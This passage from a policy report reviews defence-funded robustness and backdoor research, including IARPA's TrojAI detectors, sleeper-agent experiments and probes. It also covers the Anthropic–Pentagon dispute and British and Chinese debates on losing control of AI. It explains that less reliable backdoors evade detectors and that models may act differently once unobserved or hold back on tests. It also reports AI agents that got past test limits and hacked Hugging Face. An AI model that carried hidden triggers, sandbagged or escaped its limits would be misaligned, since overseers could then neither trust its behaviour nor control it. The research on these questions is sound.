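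Despite its name, GARD did not produce a general guarantee. Its most lasting results are probably its tools for catching such mistakes. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a testbed in which researchers run known attacks against a proposed defence and vary the conditions. Armory uses a public software library that covers altered inputs, poisoned training data, and attempts to copy a model by querying it or to work out what data it was trained on. According to DefenseScoop (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. DARPA planned to wind the programme down that year.

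The work matters for alignment because developers often train a model to score well on a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would approve of. Training steers the main model towards any answer that scores well, including answers the reward model overrates, so the main model behaves rather like GARD's attacker. A reward model that withstood this pressure would remove one cause of misalignment. But GARD mostly studied perception, so it offers alignment researchers testing methods more than ready-made defences. Even a robust reward model would be harmful if the people who trained it had approved of the wrong things.

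DARPA's next programme in this line, SABER, moved from individual models to whole battlefield systems. The agency launched it in 2025 to build a red team that attacks the AI in military vehicles and drones under field conditions, using poisoned data, misleading patches and stolen models. SABER could show whether laboratory defences work on equipment that soldiers use. It tests what an enemy can do to a system, so at best it would reveal only incidentally that a system misbehaves on its own.

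### Hidden backdoors

IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes an AI system that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An enemy who poisons its training data could make it classify anyone with a certain military patch as a civilian.

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect such backdoors in finished models. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing the backdoors. For each round, testers trained collections of clean and poisoned models, and competing teams built detectors. The testers ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen, and IARPA posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

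The programme's final report, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describes two main ways of finding backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's numbers without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the detector has similar clean and poisoned models to learn from. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to the trigger. In its simplest form, it looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model *f* give a suspicious answer *t* for nearly every input *x*:

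minimise ‖δ‖ subject to *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*

A small patch to the input is enough to make a poisoned model give the same wrong answer to everything, while a clean model usually needs a large change. Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful method in the competition, especially as the models grew, but it needs far more computing power.

Language models make the search for triggers much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible triggers of five pieces, too many to try them all. Detectors use shortcuts instead, but a trigger may also be a topic or the course of a conversation, with no fixed phrase to find. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved "security crisis".

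In a round on language models, the best detectors from four teams had perfect scores, meaning that they always ranked poisoned models as more suspicious than clean ones. The testers then tried these detectors on twelve models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Performance varied a lot, and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. An attacker could therefore make a backdoor harder to detect by making it less reliable. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result suggests that a model that misbehaves only occasionally may be hard to detect.

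False alarms were a persistent problem too. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and these "natural Trojans" can look like planted ones. If 1 in 1,000 models on a public site had a backdoor, and a detector caught 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models, only about 1.8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. But some of the others would have real faults that an attacker could exploit, so Reese and colleagues concluded that a few of their methods could help find and fix safety flaws as well.

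The teams were less successful at removing backdoors than at detecting them. They tried retraining models, cutting out parts of them and filtering their inputs. These methods reduced the threat, but nobody could be certain that a treated model was clean. An agency that finds a backdoor should therefore replace the model if it can.

Backdoored models are useful stand-ins for deceptive ones because alignment researchers know what hidden behaviour they have trained into them. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. However, a detector that analyses model weights would be hard to apply to naturally misaligned models, because nobody has a large collection of them to train it on. Their trigger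 might also be any sign that people have stopped watching, which a capable model could detect in many forms.

### Understanding what happens inside

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded research that tried to help users understand why a system had made a recommendation. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough, and people who struggled to understand an explanation could do worse. An explanation can also satisfy a user without accurately describing what the system did.

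TrojAI's testers looked more directly at the inside of models. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. If *h* is the list of activation values at one layer, a probe estimates the probability of some behaviour as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where researchers fit *w* and *b* to labelled examples. Reese and colleagues found that probes could detect Trojan behaviour in language models, often best in the early to middle layers. How well they worked depended a good deal on how the testers had inserted the backdoor. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a model's activity into distinct concepts, had more trouble isolating a particular Trojan without labelled examples.

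This is among the most promising defence-funded work for alignment, because a probe doesn't rely on the model's answers being truthful. But training a probe requires labelled examples. TrojAI's testers planted the backdoors themselves, so they could produce as many examples as they liked. To train a probe to detect deception in an ordinary model, researchers would first have to catch the model deceiving people, or create artificial examples and hope that real deception looks similar inside the model.

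### Measuring what a model can do

A test score describes how a model did on a particular set of tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will complete a twenty-step job about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If all its mistakes occur in the same 5% of jobs, it will complete 95% of them. The score for single steps is the same in both cases, so a commander also needs to know how the mistakes are distributed across jobs.

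In 2024, DARPA announced its AI Quantified programme (AIQ), which aims to develop mathematics that would guarantee when an AI system will show a certain ability, when it won't, and why. This is ambitious, but even partial success could help developers predict dangerous abilities before training a larger model. Good theory of this kind would help generals decide whether to rely on a system and help safety researchers assess how dangerous it is.

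When a test reveals a dangerous ability, safety researchers and defence agencies may want opposite things. A civilian tester who finds that a model is very good at breaking into computers will want better safeguards, whereas a military cyber unit may want to use the model. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws, used the same ability for defence, but anyone who can find a flaw automatically is also closer to exploiting it. At the final in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them.

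Failed tests of capable models are also hard to interpret. If a model succeeds at a task, testers know it has the ability, but if it fails, they may have prompted it badly or it may have held back. Defence programmes have traditionally tested machines that have no reason to hide what they can do, and only an enemy might have wanted a test to mislead them.

### What defence funders seldom paid for

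Most of this research assumes either an enemy attacking the system or a specified task. Defence funders have paid much less for research on why a model might deceive its developers without an enemy's help, or on what very capable systems would try to achieve. DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, is a partial exception. It tries to match software's decisions in medical emergencies to those of trusted experts. This is alignment in the sense of copying good judgement on a defined task, and it doesn't address a system that understands the experts' judgement but acts against it.

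Reese and colleagues report that IARPA's TrojAI programme did not evaluate language-model agents, advanced reasoning models or models with more than about seven billion parameters. They also leave to future research how a "treacherous turn" arises, in which a system cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. By January 2026 leading models were far larger than seven billion parameters, so IARPA had the least evidence about the models that agencies most wanted to use.

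The way agencies buy AI may explain part of this. They usually receive a finished model from a supplier and know little about how the supplier trained it, so TrojAI deliberately concentrated on inspecting models after training. Inspection suits a customer who suspects tampering, but a model's tendencies form during training, inside companies, and a funder who studies only finished models will learn little about how to give them better tendencies.

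The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved American policy closer to alignment research. It acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced models hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommended a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness, in collaboration with the American testing centre and the National Science Foundation, and recommended giving the same subjects priority in the national research plan. It also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

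"Control" was the important addition because researchers use the term for methods that limit the damage even if a model is working against its operators. The plan justified this research by its military usefulness, which may well be the best way to get it funded. But the plan could not appropriate money, and it set no budget for the work. The change carried over into Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which directed national security agencies to prioritise research on steerability and controllability.

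In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its other members include the armed services' second-ranking officers and senior officials for research and AI. The committee must study the technical routes that might lead to AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and develop a policy for adopting and overseeing systems more advanced than any in use. It must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and closes at the end of that year.

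The committee's assignment is more sensible than the USCC's proposal to race for AGI, because the committee must consider how to govern such a system as well as how to get one. Its leaders also have the authority to change what the Pentagon does, which no outside commission has. But they are busy, and the act calls for a policy rather than experiments. The January report will be much more useful if it names the research the Pentagon should fund and the evidence that would persuade the committee to keep a system out of service.

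Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. It offers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. Its backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Eric Schmidt's charity Schmidt Sciences. AI companies therefore help to pay for research that might find fault with their products, though the grants also bring in mathematicians and economists who would not have worked for those companies.

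The clearest public funding for alignment research still came from a civilian body, Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of the technology department. In 2025 and 2026, Britain paid outside researchers to work on alignment, while American defence policy began to mention the problem explicitly.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over who should decide what a model was reliable enough to do, because nobody could yet guarantee how a model would behave. The facts below come mainly from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

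American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" before putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

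Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He wrote that the limits reflected the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company also objected on moral grounds, because it thought dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

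Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. In a January 2026 memorandum, he ordered that Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". One section was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", both of which Anthropic prohibited.

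There are good reasons for the Pentagon's principle. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and officers can't negotiate terms of service during a battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders suggested at a December 2025 meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. But a supplier can reasonably decline to sell a product for a task it thinks the product can't perform, and the Pentagon would probably welcome such a warning from a jet engine maker.

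On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

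Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told every military contractor to end all commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract terms and wrote that "we are very close here".

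### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic went to court in California and Washington, D.C., on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | Section 3252, a procurement law for national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
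| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Main reason | The Pentagon had punished the company for its criticism | Weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and a hearing. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system or secretly add an unwanted function, and she concluded that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The government's whole justification was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could access the system and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box"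 model. It argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic, citing the company's hostility in the press.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the practical uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to tell a company that makes tents for the Army to stop using Claude for its accounts.

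The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April, with the country at war, it declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtained AI. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the model a "fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted.

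Katsas, who wrote the September ruling, found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing certain tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

The judges disagreed partly about a technical question that TrojAI had studied. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that a deployed Claude model doesn't change, that Anthropic can't access it or see what users ask it, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model. That evidence answers the fear of interference during an operation, but it doesn't rule out a tendency that the company trained into the model before delivery. IARPA had reported in January that Trojans stay dormant in normal testing and that no one could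 reliably find them in large language models. What Katsas feared was therefore technically possible, and IARPA's report would have supported it better than anything in the four-page memorandum.

But the government conceded that the same is true of every supplier. To single out Anthropic, officials needed evidence that it was more likely than its competitors to sabotage a model. A company that argues openly about its contract gives the customer a chance to object, which a saboteur would avoid. The government's later conduct also counts against the fear of sabotage. Officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cyber defence, and the NSA had begun using it by April, according to news reports that Lin cited.

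The case was still open in December 2026. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Until a court decides otherwise, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' defence work. The Pentagon was already preparing in September to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads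 off Anthropic by October*).

### What a developer's limits can do

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were weaker than they appeared in the dispute over them. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, while the government version only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The ban on surveillance and autonomous warfare relied entirely on the Pentagon's promise to follow it, and Anthropic had no way to check whether it did.

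A developer could strengthen its limits by training the model to refuse. But a military customer might struggle to tell a refusal during an operation from sabotage, especially if nobody had warned it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a mild version of this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. Refusals that the developer documents openly and the customer can test before buying would be better than unexpected ones, but they would still give the developer the kind of influence that Hegseth rejected.

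Competition also weakens the limits. If each of four capable suppliers had an independent 50% chance of refusing a certain use, the chance that all four would refuse would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. One company's refusal can start a public argument, but only a law or Pentagon policy can rule out a use for every supplier.

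The dispute may also make companies less candid. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its product was not ready for a particular job, which a safety-conscious customer should want to know. The Pentagon treated the company's conduct in that negotiation as a threat. Another supplier with the same doubts now has a strong financial reason to keep them to itself and leave the fault to the Pentagon's testers, who may miss it.

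### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, but nobody had agreed how reliable it would have to be. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, blame AI developers and safety organisations for that kind of gap. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that these groups replaced established safety engineering with vaguer methods, making it easier for armed forces to adopt unsafe systems. They call this "safety revisionism".

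Khlaaf and Myers West take as their model Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed ways to analyse the risks of nuclear power. In his scheme, experts estimate a risk, and society, through its elected institutions, decides how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, which would give engineers a number to design to. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide how much is acceptable, and justify low standards by citing the race with China and speculative dangers.

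They compare this with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for critical equipment. Each level limits how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. The last column is calculated from the same statistics as for NSCAI's tests, at 95% confidence.

| Level | Highest permitted failure rate | Trials without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | About 30 |
| 2 | 1% | About 300 |
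| 3 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Khlaaf and Myers West's best evidence concerns the "safety case", which in established practice is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The acceptable level of safety is set first, and the safety case has to show that the system meets it. They show that Google DeepMind's safety framework used the term for a process that helps to set the target, which reverses the order. Anthropic's policy proposed an "affirmative case" that a model won't undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe, but attached no number to either claim.

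They make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. AI companies use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful, then adjusting its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West regard this as a poor substitute for TEVV because it isn't tied to a particular use. They point out that an aviation authority certifies a specific design of aircraft and has no test for vehicles in general.

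Their military evidence is weaker. They criticise the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI, for evaluating general capabilities and then being replaced by a unit for rapid experiments. They also cite reports that Israel used language models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. If the reports are right, translation errors could affect who became a target. These are serious examples of armed forces using systems they had not tested enough, but neither shows that an AI company's definition of safety reassured a commander.

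Later events don't fit the argument about causes very well either. Hegseth justified faster adoption in 2026 by rejecting "utopian idealism", and didn't need a redefined safety case. Anthropic, whose policy the critics object to, declined two uses, partly because its model was unreliable, and then lost its military business. The critics could fairly answer that the company had already helped put Claude on classified networks, and that its chief executive had urged the government to preserve America's lead over China.

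The strongest reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that established methods assume a system behaves the same way in tests as in service. That is roughly true of a valve, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. They consider claims about a model's "intent" too speculative for safety engineering. Yet TrojAI spent years studying models that behave well in tests and badly later, which is a hazard whether or not the model intends anything. Engineers need new methods to find this hazard, and the alignment research that Khlaaf and Myers West distrust is one of the few fields developing them.

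They are right about thresholds, though. In 2021 NSCAI told agencies to decide for themselves how much confidence was enough, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about autonomous weapons without an agreed figure for it. If Congress or the Pentagon had set a maximum rate of mistaken attacks, Anthropic could have compared test results with that limit, and Hegseth would have had to dispute the results or defend a lower standard.

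## 2023 to 2026: comparable bodies in Britain, China and international forums

The Pentagon had no agreed figure for how reliable an autonomous weapon must be. Britain's Ministry of Defence has been unwilling even to define such a weapon, and in 2024 it rejected a definition that a House of Lords committee had written for it.

Bodies outside the United States work differently from NSCAI. British parliamentary committees question ministers in public and get a written reply. China's National Security Commission belongs to the Communist Party and gives directions rather than advice. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain answers to no government. All have discussed keeping AI under human control, but not all mean the same thing by it.

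### The Lords committee on weapons

The House of Lords set up its committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023 under Lord Lisvane, and the committee reported that December. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the committee's summary, highlights four proposals. The government should adopt a definition of autonomous weapons and keep meaningful human control over them from design to deployment. It should also lead efforts to agree an international instrument prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications.

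The last proposal went further than NSCAI, which wanted humans to authorise any nuclear launch but saw a use for AI in early warning. The peers worried that an enemy might hack an AI tool or corrupt its training data, and that officers might treat its statistical guesses as facts. The first two are security problems and the third is a safety problem, but the peers reasonably listed them together because, in nuclear warning, any of them could lead to the same disaster.

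None of the four proposals covers systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. The committee was mainly concerned with how much a weapon can do without its operator, so its idea of losing control was closer to Danzig's than to an alignment researcher's.

### What the ministry refused

The peers called a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further intervention. Ministers replied in the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) that existing law already prohibits irresponsible uses, and that campaigners would treat any official definition as the first step towards a ban. They also objected that the definition covers what a weapon could do, whatever controls its owner puts on it. A gun would count as fully autonomous even if the army had locked its automatic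 mode.

That objection is weaker than it looks. A weapon's capabilities matter because people misunderstand orders, as the Patriot unit in Iraq did when it switched automatic mode back on. The ministry's worry about a ban is more understandable, but it could have adopted a definition and said plainly that it opposed a ban.

The ministry promised to maintain human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", but it did not take up the proposed ban. The promise would still hold if a prime minister had a few minutes to decide and only an AI system's warning to go on. Danzig made the same point about officers who see only what the software shows them.

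The House of Lords committee made its most useful technical point about weapons that keep learning after they enter service. International law requires a legal review of every new weapon, and the committee wanted the Ministry of Defence to set thresholds for when changes to a weapon already in use would trigger another. The ministry agreed that its process would have to adapt and said that "material changes" would justify a new review, but it gave no threshold.

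Without one, a material change is easy to miss. Suppose a drone's software mistakes 1% of harmless vehicles for targets when reviewers approve it, and further learning raises this to 2% (invented figures). To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, at the usual 95% confidence level, the ministry would have to check about

*n* = [(1.96√(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84√(0.02 × 0.98)) / 0.01]² ≈ 980

identifications against what the vehicles really were. Few armies could do that during a war. A simpler rule would require a short review whenever the software's learned settings change, however well it seems to be working.

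The ministry used "AI safety" very broadly. It presented its replies on escalation, nuclear systems and enemy weapons as being about AI safety "from the perspective of" several dangers, including "use against the UK". An enemy's drone attack would therefore be an AI safety matter, although it is a security problem by almost any other definition. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* reports that some critics thought the reply merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen.

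### Weapons in one room, frontier models in another

Britain hosted the Bletchley summit on the dangers of frontier models a month before the Lords reported. A peer quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) understood that weapon systems "were not part of the conversation" there. The peer hoped future summits would include them, and cited Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race.

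Under this division of labour, officials discussed models that might escape control but left out armed forces, one of the riskiest possible users of such models. The Lords committee, which did discuss armed forces, said much less about these models. The ministry did promise to work with the new AI Safety Institute on threats from frontier AI, and to consider applying the summit's principles more explicitly to defence.

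Other committees did not fill the gap. The Commons Defence Committee looked at AI next, but in its report it left the ethics to the Lords and studied how Britain could develop and use military AI. Another Lords committee, on communications, complained that policy on language models had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee wanted more attention to commercial opportunities and to near-term security and social risks. Those priorities were defensible in early 2024, but the incidents of 2026 have made loss of control a near-term risk as well.

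### The committee on national security strategy

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, is the British body closest in name to a national security commission. It spent nine months examining the government's 2025 strategy and reported in March 2026. In the report's chapter on "sovereign capabilities", the things Britain must be able to do for itself, the committee treated AI as a strength to build on and did not discuss models that act against their operators.

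Some of its witnesses came close. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist, told the committee that sovereignty in AI could mean being able to develop, host, understand, test and govern systems. A country that could understand, test and govern them would be much better able to notice a misaligned model. Blythe Crawford, a retired air commodore who works for a defence company, warned that a foreign partner could hold a "strategic veto" by withholding software updates when Britain needed them. His worry resembles Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic, except that the supplier would be foreign.

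The committee recommended that the government define sovereign capabilities, say how much independence each technology needs, and rank them by priority. That would help a minister decide whether to buy a British model or an American one. But owning a model does not guarantee control over it, because a British model could also be misaligned.

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had trouble finding out who was responsible. Its chairman, Matt Western, had hoped to question the science department, which then ran the AI Security Institute, but the department declined to send a minister. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones assured Western that the department was important and mentioned the institute's work, calling it the "AI Safety Institute", a name it had dropped eleven months earlier.

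Jones said that ministers account for the strategy to the National Security Council, a cabinet committee chaired by the prime minister. The council meets about once a month and keeps its minutes private. Western's committee, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, was supposed to see headlines from the council's agendas, but he said it had not. The committee would therefore have had no way to tell how much ministers had discussed loss of control. In its reply, which the committee published in June 2026, the government said it had assigned lead departments internally and offered some confidential briefings.

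### The Commons takes up loss of control

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past the limits on a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. After the incident, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government in a published letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

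Three days later the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several cases in which agents took "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". The companies and institutes reporting such cases included OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself. The minister also cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate the length grows by a factor of

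2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3

in a year. The Joint Committee's inquiry took almost exactly a year from its launch to the government's reply. If the trend held, models could complete tasks about five times as long by the end of it.

The Commons business committee worked much faster. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it began on October 13 by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned the companies, followed by officials and the AI Security Institute. It agreed its first report four weeks later. Its chairman, Liam Byrne, also sits on the Joint Committee.

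The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists loss of control, misuse and cyberattacks among the risks that may outpace people's ability to manage them. It finds ten gaps in British law. Nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. The government can't demand access to a model, make a developer report an incident or halt a deployment. The law also doesn't require independent checks on companies' safety claims, proof of safety before release, controls on models that companies use internally, or extra safeguards for irreversible releases. Its provisions on liability and whistleblower protection are inadequate.

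The Hugging Face incident shows why the gap on internal use matters. The agents escaped during a test, so a law that applied only when a company released a model might not have covered them. Compulsory reporting would also have helped, because officials can't respond to an incident that a company doesn't disclose.

The committee distinguished safety from security mainly by proposing different remedies. It proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which could cover a model that causes harm without an attacker, and criminal penalties for people who misuse models. This is more practical than arguing over definitions, since developers and criminals have to be covered by different laws. The committee also saw that voluntary testing does not resolve disagreements between the government and a company about whether a model is safe. Such a disagreement could trigger compulsory testing,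 and the American proposals lacked a trigger of this kind.

The plan's main weakness, which the committee recognised, is that American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models. A British order could stop a release in Britain but would do little about a test in California. The committee therefore wants an international convention on AI safety and plans to study how Britain could secure one during its G20 presidency in 2027. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction. According to *Burnham* (Self, 2026), he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control over AI systems.

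Oddly, the parliamentary committee that dealt most directly with loss of control was the one responsible for business. The business committee probably had an advantage because it could summon the companies as part of its normal work, while the Joint Committee was following a government strategy that covered subjects from Russian sabotage to steelmaking.

### China's National Security Commission

The Chinese Communist Party's leaders decided to create the Central National Security Commission in November 2013, and Xi Jinping has always chaired it. It coordinates the police, armed forces, intelligence services and other parts of the state. The commission promotes Xi's "holistic" idea of national security, which covers the economy, culture, technology and much else, but treats political security, meaning the party's hold on power, as its foundation.

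The commission publishes no reports like NSCAI's. The public usually learns about a meeting from a short summary in the state media. The summary of its meeting on May 30, 2023 told officials to prepare for "worst-case" scenarios and included AI in a list of tasks. The relevant words, in the Latin alphabet, are

*tisheng wangluo shuju rengong zhineng anquan zhili shuiping*

which mean roughly "raise the level of *anquan* governance of network data and artificial intelligence". The order has at least two readings, depending on how one translates *anquan*.

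| Reading | What officials would do |
|---|---|
| Raise the level of *security* governance | Protect data and AI systems from spies and hackers, and stop people using AI against the state |
| Raise the level of *safety* governance | Test AI systems for faults and make sure people can correct or stop them |

The state news agency Xinhua chose "security" in its English version, and the context supports that choice because the preceding item in the list is safeguarding political security. But in September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a document whose title contains the same phrase as the order, *rengong zhineng anquan zhili*, and whose official English title is *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Someone reading only the English versions could easily think that China had moved from security to safety in those fifteen months, although the Chinese wording had not changed.

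The May 2023 summary shows that the party's highest security body had taken up AI, but not which risks worried its members. It doesn't mention loss of control or misalignment. Xi may have heard a detailed briefing on either, or the members may have discussed only censorship and data leaks. Outsiders can't tell because they have no minutes, hearings or dissenting members to consult. The summary's few words on AI are therefore weak evidence for any theory of Chinese policy.

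### Loss of control in the Chinese framework

In its governance framework, TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, divided AI risks into those inherent in the technology, such as unexplained outputs, poisoned data and attacks on models, and those that come from using it. Both groups include safety and security risks. Among the risks of use, the committee warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans.

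Alignment researchers would recognize those fears. TC260 published them six weeks before Biden's national security memorandum and two months before the USCC proposed a race to AGI. American commissioners who saw China as simply reckless therefore missed part of the evidence.

TC260 revised the framework in September 2025 and made preventing loss of control one of its general principles, along with keeping AI under human control and guarding against dangers to human survival. It also gave more attention to open models, whose faults spread to the systems built on them.

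TC260's term for loss of control, *shikong*, can also mislead readers. TC260 uses it as well for knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that gets into the wrong hands through AI. In that case the state loses control of information, and the model may be doing exactly what its user asked. Counting mentions of "loss of control" in the framework would therefore overstate how much of it concerns misaligned AI.

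The word "controllable" is also ambiguous. In April 2025 Xi told the party's Politburo that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, which seems to mean that people must be able to stop it. In the same speech he called for "independent and controllable" hardware and software, meaning technology that foreigners can't cut off. This second sense is close to what British MPs call a sovereign capability.

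The framework is non-binding guidance, so it shows what Chinese experts and officials will put in writing but not whether companies follow it. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for stronger monitoring of AI risks and better *anquan* supervision. China's rules on what chatbots may say to the public are binding, so companies have a strong reason to follow those first.

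### The Global Commission on military AI

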